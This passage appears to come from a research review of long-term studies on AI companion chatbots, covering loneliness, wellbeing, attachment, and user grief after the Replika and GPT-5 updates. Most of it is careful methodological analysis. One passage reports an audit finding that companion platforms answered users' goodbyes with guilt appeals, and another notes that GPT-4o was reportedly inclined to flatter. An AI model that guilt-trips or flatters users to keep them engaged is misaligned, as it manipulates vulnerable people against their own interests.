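The wellbeing score is the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, only one of which is for loneliness. The ratings for loneliness and bad feelings are reversed so that a higher score is always better.

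### Who was still engaged a year later

By the second survey, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the chatbots. People whose initial intensity was one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of continuing. Those who had named companionship as their main purpose were no more likely to continue than the others.

Heavier users in the first survey mostly remained heavier users in the second, with a coefficient of 0.43 for intensity of use. Initial intensity also predicted more companionship use (0.32) and more self-disclosure (0.28) a year later, after adjustment for people's initial levels of both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of engagement reinforce one another.

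These coefficients show that people tended to keep their place relative to other users, which can happen even if everyone's use declines. Average scores on all seven intensity questions were lower in the second survey, partly because heavy users were less likely to take part again. But among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. Few people described a romance (3.3% in the first survey and 3.6% in the second).

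### Sustained use and lower wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways in which a companion could affect wellbeing. In the first, early engagement leads to continued engagement, which then lowers wellbeing. For intensity, the two links multiply to:

0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

A user whose intensity was one standard deviation above average at the start would therefore score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later. The estimates for self-disclosure and for companionship use identified from the keywords were both −0.02. When companionship use was identified from people's own stated purpose, the estimate was −0.01 and not significant, so the evidence is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests.

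The first link covers a year, but the second connects use and wellbeing that people reported in the same survey. Initial intensity had no significant direct link with later wellbeing (−0.03, p = 0.51). The researchers also simulated how much people might have used chatbots at points between the two surveys. The association between simulated use and wellbeing was negative at every point, but weaker at points closer to the first survey. This pattern would be expected if only recent use matters, but also if people who happened to feel bad around the time of the second survey were using chatbots more because of it.

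Zhang and colleagues did not test this reverse explanation. They did not include initial wellbeing among their predictors of later engagement, so their results do not show whether unhappy users went on to use chatbots more.

### Time with other people

The second proposed pathway is social displacement. If evenings with a chatbot replace evenings with friends, wellbeing could suffer even if the conversations themselves do no harm. Zhang and colleagues estimated two links:

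- engagement (intensity) → time with people: −0.17
- time with people → wellbeing: 0.14

Their product is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024, or about −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to −0.01). The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same.

This is a very small effect. The published statistics imply that the wellbeing score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a user whose intensity is one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. Changing a single answer by one step, say from 5 to 4 on belonging, would lower the score five times as much. In an earlier survey, most of the same researchers set 0.10 as the smallest coefficient of interest. The analysis does not identify any group with a larger effect.

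The estimates do not support the abstract's further claim that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the link between engagement and wellbeing. Lower contact accounted for only about 30% of the link. After the researchers adjusted for time with people, a direct link of −0.06 remained, though it was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Among the 331 people still using chatbots, lower contact accounted for about a sixth of the link, and the remaining direct link was −0.11 and clearly significant.

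A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about time with people only once, and displacement means a change in that time. Someone who reported half an hour a day may have spent just as little time with others a year earlier. The question also left out phone calls and messages.

The data on chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in this analysis all come from the second survey, so we can't tell which came first. Depression that began between the surveys could explain heavy use, less time with friends and low wellbeing.

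People were already talking to each other less before AI companions became popular. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings of over 2,000 people from 22 studies. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in total. The article also describes an experiment in which people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot were more likely to then have it with the actual person.

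### The 63% who did not return

The researchers could not contact most of the missing participants, because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than 90% completed the second survey.

Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return for the second survey, while single people were more likely to. Average wellbeing was about 4.8 in the first survey and about 4.4 in the second, but this does not show that users became less happy, because those who returned had been less happy to begin with.

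Zhang and colleagues used a method called a Heckman selection correction. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers to the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. For the wellbeing analyses, they then calculated an extra term and added it to each equation:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the person's predicted score for returning, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that score, and Φ(z) is the predicted probability of returning. The term λ is larger for people who were less likely to return. It is 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance of returning and about 0.20 for someone with a 90% chance. If returning participants with a high λ differ from the other returning participants, the people who did not return probably differ too.

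In the displacement analysis, λ was almost unrelated to wellbeing (−0.01) but clearly related to time with people (0.18). Participants who resembled the dropouts spent more time with others, so the missing users were probably more sociable than those who returned. The correction therefore matters most for the link between chatbot use and time with people. It relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove all bias.

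### Small social networks and self-disclosure

The earlier survey describes in more detail who uses Character.AI for company. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users once, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in 2026. The two studies should not count as independent evidence, because many people probably took part in both. The recruitment rules were the same, and the samples have nearly the same make-up.

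Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people only for their main purpose will therefore miss much of this use.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and more willing to confide in chatbots. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale than others who used them just as intensively.

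More intensive use in general, however, went with higher wellbeing, the opposite of the year-long result. The survey compared people at one point in time, while the later study tested whether heavy users ended the year worse off than their initial wellbeing would predict. Cheerful people may also score higher on the intensity scale, since it includes a question about whether they are proud to tell others about their chatbots.

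The wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves. At an average level of self-disclosure, companionship users scored 0.28 points lower than others. Each standard deviation of self-disclosure added 0.38 points to the gap, so it was 0.66 points among people one standard deviation above average. This pattern was significant only when the researchers classified users by their stated main purpose, not by the keywords.

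Confiding in friends is usually linked to better wellbeing. The chat histories suggest that people who confided a lot in chatbots had more problems to talk about, which may explain why the same link did not appear here. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Some users described mental health problems that began in childhood, so a recent app cannot have caused them.

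Companionship use neither weakened nor strengthened the link between a small social network and low wellbeing. The survey therefore provides no evidence that chatbots make up for missing friends, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) also goes further than the survey's results support. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study with the opposite result, where companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people.

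### Does loneliness come first?

With more than two surveys, researchers can examine in the same study whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, there were four surveys, four months apart; 2,149 people completed at least one and 979 completed all four.

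Folk and Dunn asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% used them this way at any one time, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. The participants were therefore mostly ordinary adults, unlike the committed users in the Character.AI studies.

The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

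| | Single question on emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did loneliness predict more social chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more social chatbot use predict greater loneliness four months later? | Yes | No |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first finding appeared with both measures. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot would not easily change, while feelings of isolation shift more readily. Her explanation is plausible, but a result that depends on one question needs to be replicated. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

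The researchers also checked whether events such as a break-up could explain the pattern. People felt less connected after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more. Moving house, starting a relationship and becoming a parent did not predict more chatbot use either. This makes sudden events a less likely explanation, although a list of major events would not include a friendship that slowly fades.

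De Freitas points out that the panel had no non-AI control. Most participants did not use chatbots socially, but they had not been assigned to that group. The study also cannot show whether using chatbots differs from other solitary evening activities, such as watching television.

### Relief in the moment and loneliness over time

Experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) seem to contradict these findings. In one, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity. The table shows average ratings out of 100, from groups of 32 to 58 people.

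| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The three kinds of conversation significantly reduced loneliness, by about 7 to 10 points, but YouTube did not. The second row is less reliable than the others because only 37% of those told that the chatbot was a person believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest.

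De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness each day. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the companion, loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller and about the same on each of the other six. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the companion.

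Chats can relieve loneliness in the short term even if the user grows lonelier over the long term. Suppose a user's loneliness is 40 out of 100 before a chat and 34 after it, and the relief is gone by the next day. If the user also starts to turn down invitations, their loneliness a year later might be 46 before a chat and 40 after it. Each chat still lowers loneliness by six points, but the user is now as lonely after a chat as they used to be before one.

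The relief also makes reverse causation more plausible. If talking to a chatbot eases loneliness, lonely people have more reason to do it, so heavy users will be lonelier than average even if the conversations do no lasting harm. Similarly, people who take a lot of painkillers tend to be in more pain than others.

Another possibility is that a companion meets one need, such as feeling understood, but not another, such as having someone to eat dinner with. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially. Users with closer bonds to their AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but the closeness of the bond was only weakly related to their general loneliness.

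Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if nothing else is available but should not replace meals. Long randomised trials are needed to show whether chatbots do lasting harm. Fortune (2026) reports on one of the largest so far, which involved 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half of them held personal conversations with AI chatbots while the others carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier.

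This is stronger evidence of harm than either year-long study provides, because participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbots or not. It does not necessarily conflict with the three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano, which found no significant effect on loneliness but was too small to detect a slight one. With over 12,000 people, researchers can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise could be real but small. The comparison group also had no task, so the rise might have come from talking about one's personal life every day, which could draw attention to what is missing from it even if the listener were human.

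Neither the Character.AI studies nor Folk and Dunn's panel varied how human-like the chatbots were. Zhang and colleagues asked in the first survey how human the characters seemed, but in the year-long study they used the answers only to help predict who would return. The results therefore concern heavy or companionship use, and a less human-like chatbot that people used just as much might have had the same effects.

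Among these studies, only a single-session experiment by De Freitas and colleagues provides even limited evidence on the effect of human-likeness. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal "AI assistant" reduced it by 2.1. A third chatbot, which could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no significant difference. People also felt far more heard by Jessie than by the assistant (70.6 against 24.9 out of 100). But Jessie had a human name as well as a warmer manner, and the assistant's messages were labelled as AI-generated, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these features. It also measured loneliness only once after a 15-minute conversation.

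## When a companion is changed: the Replika and GPT-5 updates

Surveys mostly record how people feel about a companion they still have. Twice in recent years, a company abruptly changed an AI that many people had talked to for months or longer, which let researchers study how users reacted to losing it.

### What each company removed and restored

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, the company that makes Replika, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Subscribers had used it to flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka gave no warning. Companions that had reciprocated now bluntly changed the subject, and users did not know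 why or how long this would last. Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some people on the free version, which never included erotic role-play, also complained that their companion's personality had changed, so the update may have affected more than sexual content. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

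In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it had announced in advance, as the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the previous default, GPT-4o. The new model was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% showed emotional attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend or using a name the user had given it. But the researcher concluded that the forced switch, not attachment alone, was the main cause of the protest.

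### Reactions on Reddit

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues treat both updates as natural experiments. The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update, according to Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). Their paper also includes seven surveys with 1,452 participants in total, according to Hamada and Gu.

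| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about an attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss became more common on both sets of forums, especially Replika's. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

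The 2024 paper is an earlier version of this research that covers only Replika, and it shows how the team ruled out some other explanations. A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of the update, so they also examined the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022:

estimated effect = 11 − (−1) = 12 percentage points

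A comparison with a different Replika update, in June 2023, estimated a 15-point rise. Both estimates are well below the 25-point rise in the published paper, presumably because the two versions of the paper classified posts or chose days differently. All three estimates show an increase, but its size is less certain.

Neither comparison accounts for a change in who was posting. After the Replika update, posts per day rose from 93 to 374. If unhappy users who had rarely posted joined in, the share of negative posts would rise even if most users did not mind the change. The software also misclassified some posts. When the researchers checked 100 posts it had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

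The mental health figures also need careful interpretation, because they cover only people who wrote about losing an attachment. Among all the Replika posts in the earlier version, a keyword search found mental health language in 0.13% before the update and 0.65% after it. The share containing the word "refund" rose from 0.10% to 3.30%. De Freitas told Boles that the posts provide linguistic signs of distress, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users probably react more strongly than average.

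### Mourning compared with disappointment

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that several things they used or loved no longer existed, to find out whether they would grieve or just be annoyed. Participants rated their disappointment and mourning over each loss on 100-point scales. The mourning score combined two statements, that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning.

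Survey participants expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika (74.9) as at losing their favourite app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than any app, car, brand, voice assistant or game character, and only a pet scored higher (74.8). Heavy use may explain part of Replika's lead, since how often people used something accounted for more of the variation in expected mourning than the type of thing it was. Replika's chief executive also helped publicise the survey on the company's official channels, which probably attracted loyal users.

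A randomised experiment tested whether a change in a companion's manner was enough to cause mourning. The researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion as it was or made it cold and uninterested. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. The table shows average mourning.

| Imagined update | No way back | Could return to the old version |
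|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the old version reduced mourning by about 12 points, but people still mourned far more than they did for an unchanged companion. Luka's decision to restore the old version may therefore have repaired only part of the damage. When the companion hadn't changed, offering the option made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference.

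Users can feel a sense of loss even when an update improves their companion. In another experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 13.9 for an unchanged companion and 21.4 for one that had become better at understanding language. The average was 40.0 when the companion could also talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as progress, but users who valued GPT-4o for its warmth judged it by a different standard. In all these experiments, participants only predicted how they would feel about an imaginary event.

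People who actually lost a companion have reported similar reactions. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of altered or discontinued companions, in which users reported distress at separation, depressive symptoms and isolation. An update can cause what psychologists call an ambiguous loss, because the companion keeps its name but no longer seems the same. Grief for a chatbot can also be lonelier because friends may not take it seriously. The review cannot show how common such grief is, since it excluded studies that did not examine dependence or grief. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues also note that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companions as a clinical disorder.

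### The four markers of attachment

Grief alone does not establish attachment in the psychological sense. Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adults. In his 2026 paper on attachment and caregiving, De Freitas argues that AI companions meet all four markers of attachment.

| Marker | What it means | Some of the evidence De Freitas cites |
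|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Wanting to stay physically or psychologically near the attachment figure | In interviews with 14 Replika users, some kept the app open at work or talked to it at bedtime |
| Distress at separation | Sadness and longing when the figure is absent or lost | Reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 updates |
| Comfort under stress | Turning to the figure for relief (a "safe haven") | Companions ease loneliness for a while; 12% of 1,060 American teenagers used them for emotional or mental health support |
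| A secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore and pursue goals | Students given a wellbeing chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university |

De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest, because studies rarely compare chatbots with other kinds of support. The evidence for each criterion also comes from different people. Those who grieve when the app changes may not be the ones who chat with it at bedtime or use it as a secure base. None of these studies shows the same users meeting all four criteria with the same companion.

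De Freitas goes further and calls companions "hyper" attachment objects. He thinks no pet, celebrity or human partner matches the way they reply, seem to empathise, validate the user, rarely judge and are always available, all at once. In one of his team's surveys, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. These users were hardly typical, since they felt about as close to apps and brands as to colleagues and acquaintances. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

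Psychologists distinguish the caregiving system, the urge to look after others, from the attachment system, the urge to seek comfort from them. De Freitas argues that when a companion responds to a goodbye with guilt appeals, it draws on both systems, so a user who leaves loses a source of comfort as well as a character that seems to need them. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used such tactics. In one example, the character grabbed the user's wrist in role-play.

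### The case against attachment and addiction

In a 2026 review of 12 studies of robots, scripted chatbots and language models, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues apply the same four markers and reach a different conclusion. They accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems but conclude that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

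Their main objection is that researchers use clinical words for ordinary experiences. A user can enjoy a chatbot's company, feel that someone is there, or believe it has feelings without being attached to it. For instance, one of the 12 studies found that 90% of student Replika users felt moderate to high social support from the app. Such support is relevant to comfort under stress, but researchers can infer little from it about separation or a secure base. The labels can also be very broad. In a survey of 7,027 people in four countries, at least a third reported some attachment-related behaviour, according to Silicon Canals, with examples ranging from using polite language to missing the chatbot after time away.

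Impram and colleagues are equally strict about addiction. They count using a chatbot for reassurance as addiction only if users also lose control over the habit, neglect other parts of life for it, or continue despite conflict and harm. Other researchers use the word more readily. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger over Replika's change to withdrawal, though it acknowledges that the pattern may not be clinically diagnosable. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe addictions to role-play, to companions and to endless questions. The users' accounts they cite include failed attempts to quit, which are closer to Impram and colleagues' criteria than grief after an update. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes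 that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

Impram and colleagues do not claim that their review covers every relevant study, and the records of the original search no longer exist. The review includes work only up to 2025, before the full study of both updates appeared. They conclude that attachment remains unproven, which does not rule out that some users are attached.

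Most users of general assistants probably do not experience a break as a painful separation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than the others (a coefficient of −0.10) and spent more time socialising. But 84% used AI mostly for productivity, and everyone knew the break would end, so the trial shows little about how losing a companion for good affects people.

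### Evidence that both sides could accept

Because both sides use the same four markers, better data could resolve much of the dispute. A convincing study would recruit companion users before a planned update and test for all four markers in the same people. Researchers could check whether upset users turn to their own companion rather than another chatbot, and whether it calms them more. They could compare users' distress after the update with their distress at losing another app they use just as often. To test for a secure base, they could see whether people take on harder tasks when they know the companion will be available afterwards.

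Impram and colleagues object to studies that lump together robots, scripted chatbots and language models, so they would presumably want separate results for each. De Freitas also proposes tests of the caregiving argument. If he is right, users whose attachment researchers have increased should respond more strongly to a companion's guilt appeals. People who feel responsible for their companion should also spend less time with other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort they seek from it.

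To establish addiction, researchers would need to follow people over time and record failed attempts to stop, neglected work or relationships, and continued use despite harm. Distress after an update is not enough to show addiction, because both grief and withdrawal could cause it. It would be more informative to study what people accept as a replacement. A smoker in withdrawal can be satisfied with another brand of cigarette, but a bereaved person does not want just any new partner. Similarly, another app that offers erotic chat or flattery should relieve users who mostly miss those features, but not users who miss a particular companion.

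On 15 July 2026, at least two major platforms in China withdrew human-like agents that users had created, as new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). Some exported years of messages and tried to rebuild their partner in other software. Others refused because they believed that a copy with the same memories would not be the same companion. One woman now falls asleep rereading old conversations. These anecdotal accounts fit grief for a particular partner better than craving for a service, but journalists are more likely to hear from the most affected users.

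### Human-likeness and the expectation of continuity

The updates disappointed users by taking away behaviour they had come to expect from Replika and GPT-4o, whereas Mitsuku and Karotz had failed to do what people hoped in the first place. A person's character rarely changes overnight, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may expect the same stability from it, but software companies change their products often. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed a way for such relationships to end.

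Personality seems to matter more than appearance in whether people see a companion as the same one after a change. De Freitas and colleagues asked people to imagine different changes to a companion. Those who imagined it turning cold or refusing erotic role-play felt more strongly that it was no longer the same companion than those who imagined it losing its facial expressions. This agrees with earlier research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality. But the changes in the study were imagined, and losing facial expressions is a smaller change than losing a whole face or a familiar voice.

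Users formed bonds with GPT-4o, which had no face. This confirms what Chen and colleagues' interviews suggested, that attachment-like feelings do not require a lifelike body. People also mourn machines that do not look human. Hamada and Gu mention that Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since 2015 for AIBO robot dogs beyond repair, and that one head priest has conducted them for nearly 900 dogs.

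The updates cannot show whether having a body strengthens a companion's bond with its users. Replika has an avatar and its users reacted more strongly than ChatGPT's, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Luka markets Replika for relationships, and about half of Replika's users had a romantic one with their companion. Luka also removed sexual intimacy without notice, which some users took as a personal rejection. Any of these differences could explain the stronger reaction. To isolate the avatar's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some users of the same companion to use it without a face, then compare how the two groups react to the same update months later.

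## What the cases share and why their results differ

None of the studies described so far isolates the long-term effect of human-likeness. To do that, a study would have to randomly assign people to versions of one agent that differ in a single human-like feature, and follow them through a year or more of ordinary use. The table lists the main cases. Where it gives only one number of people for a study, that is how many the researchers analysed.

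| Agent | What varied | Length | People, start → end | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geminoid, Robovie | Body | One hour | 58 | Each other | Eeriness, liking |
| Furhat | Face | About two weeks | 52 | Other faces | Discomfort, liking |
| Laura | Manner | One month | 101 → 89 | Reserved Laura, no agent | Bond, exercise |
| Mitsuku | Nothing | Three weeks | 118 | None | Friendship |
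| Karotz | Nothing | Six months | 21 → 7 interviewed | None | Use, attachment |
| Pepper | Framing of questions | Five weeks | 40 → 39 | Pandemic questions | Disclosure, loneliness |
| Whale and human avatars | Figure and voice | Two months | 576 → 287 | Text chatbot, no conversation | Product choice, attitudes |
| Blossom | Body and voice | 15 days | 38 | Text chatbot, worksheets | Disclosure, distress |
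| ChatGPT | Voice and manner | Four weeks | 2,539 → 981 | Text | Loneliness, dependence |
| Relationship-seeking chatbot | Manner | Four weeks | 2,028 → about 91% | Colder versions | Attachment, health |
| Replika | Whether people used it | Three weeks | 183 → 155 | Word games | Loneliness, social health |
| Sam | Whether people used it | Two weeks | 296 | Another student, diary | Loneliness |
| Character.AI | Nothing | 12 months | 1,182 → 439 | Lighter users | Wellbeing |
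| Replika and GPT-5 updates | The agent itself | 30 days each side | 54,861 posts | Before the update | Negative posts |

Seven of these studies compared more and less human-like versions of an agent, and none followed people for much more than two months. The two longest studies, which used Karotz and Character.AI, did not vary the agent.

Some of the results seem to contradict each other. People lost interest in Mitsuku but warmed to Pepper. A friendlier manner increased attachment, while a voice had no significant effect on emotional dependence. Loneliness fell among people who talked to Pepper or ChatGPT, yet Replika did no better than word games, and sustained use of Character.AI was associated with lower wellbeing. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which feature varied, who took part, how much they used the agent and what it was compared with.

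### Different features, different effects

Within one experiment, a human-like feature can affect one outcome and not another. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, all four avatars changed product choices more than the text chatbot did, but only the whale, Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson also changed attitudes more. A spoken conversation with a visible figure may be enough to change a choice on a screen, while attitudes may depend more on who the figure is. The evidence for this comes mostly from the whale, the only avatar that reliably changed attitudes more than the unnamed woman did.

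The avatars may also have persuaded people in different ways. Credibility ratings could account for about a quarter of the whale's advantage over the chatbot in product choice, but almost none of Thunberg's advantage, which was the largest. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may have found the whale credible because it had already persuaded them.

Features can also work against each other. In the first version of their paper on the ChatGPT trial, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages. On average, 47% of messages were empathetic in the text version, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. With the engaging voice, the chatbot also ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that a voice system may interrupt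 people before they finish a thought.

These lapses may have offset any benefit of sounding more like a person. The relationship-seeking trial avoided this problem by varying the agent's manner without adding a voice.

### Recruits and existing users

Researchers recruited people to use Mitsuku, while the participants in *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* had chosen Replika themselves. According to Guingrich and Graziano, these participants had started using it within the previous eight weeks. Even so, people who quickly found Replika dull had probably stopped using it before the researchers could recruit them.

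Recruited participants have the opposite limitation, because many have little interest in a companion. In the ChatGPT trial, 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so no version of the chatbot could have lowered it much. Participants with more experience of companion chatbots were more dependent at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their first score. They may have brought habits from earlier chatbots, much as Hwang and colleagues' participants brought their feelings to Study Bot.

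Dropout can change the makeup of a study's sample. Among the Character.AI users, the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific was the strongest predictor of returning after a year. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning doubled with each standard deviation increase in Prolific experience. The year-long results therefore overrepresent experienced survey-takers as well as lighter users.

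### Weeks of study and hours of contact

A long study does not always involve much contact with the agent. Participants talked to Mitsuku seven times for five minutes each, a total of 35 minutes over three weeks. The avatar experiment lasted two months, but the first conversation averaged less than six minutes, and many people may have had only one more before the final measurement. ChatGPT users averaged 5.3 minutes a day for 28 days, or about two and a half hours in total. Replika users spent at least ten minutes a day with it on an average of 6.6 days a week for three weeks, or at least 3.3 hours in total.

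Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour a day would pass all these totals within about a week. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. A month-long trial may therefore involve only as much conversation as a committed user has in the first few days. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that a relationship takes about a week of regular use to form, so Mitsuku's users may never have formed one.

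How human-like an agent is can also affect how much people use it. In the ChatGPT trial, people averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Over a year, the gap between text and the engaging voice would add up to about 11 hours. That is not much for an average user, and a difference like this cannot appear in trials that fix the length of conversations.

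### No activity, a game, text or a person

The same change can look like a benefit, no effect or a disadvantage, depending on the comparison group. In an invented example, loneliness falls over a month by two points among students who use a chatbot, two among those who play word games and four among those who text another student. It does not change among those who carry on as usual. The chatbot reduces loneliness more than carrying on as usual, as much as word games, and less than texting another student.

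The trials of Replika and Sam fit this example fairly well, but the choice of comparison cannot explain every disagreement. The French trial of 12,365 adults does not fit, because people with a chatbot became lonelier while the comparison group carried on as usual.

What a study can show also depends on its comparison group. Comparing voice with text, as in the ChatGPT trial, can show whether a voice matters, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Researchers can test whether a chatbot is worth using by comparing it with a game or a person, though this reveals little about human-likeness.

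### What counts as a long-term study

The label "longitudinal" is a poor guide to what researchers did. *A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi, 2026) describes a review of 17 longitudinal studies by Pi and Rosco Hunter. Most of the papers used the word but none defined it, and few tracked how behaviour or wellbeing changed during the study instead of comparing the start with the end. Pi and Hunter want clear criteria for the term, preregistered protocols, more varied participants and stronger ethical safeguards. They also list little-studied questions, such as whether months with an overly agreeable companion make people less able to cope with disagreement elsewhere.

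There is less research on agents with a visible body. In *Grasping the Complexity of UX in the Long-Term*, Marino, Ciliani and colleagues (2025) searched five databases and found 471 publications (the abstract gives 147, probably by mistake). Only 13 evaluated people's experience with an embodied agent, and only three of those did so over time. Two of the three appear to be the plan and the results of one Dutch study, which would leave two separate studies.

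The review understates how much research exists because it excluded robots, virtual reality and conference proceedings and searched for the phrase "user experience". None of its three papers is about an agent in the table. Its more useful point is that researchers have many standard questionnaires for whether an agent is pleasant and easy to use, but few for trust, bonding or empathy. Marino and colleagues suggest borrowing questionnaires for these from other fields, as Laura's designers did with one from psychotherapy, and repeating them at intervals.

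In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed building measurement into the technology. They called for ways to detect changes in users from their conversations, collections of conversations spanning long periods, and training methods that account for long-term harm. For instance, someone who mentions depressive thoughts once a week for ten weeks may be at greater risk than someone who mentions them ten times in one conversation, who may just be curious about the subject. But a safety check that examines each conversation separately would find only one mention at a time in the first case.

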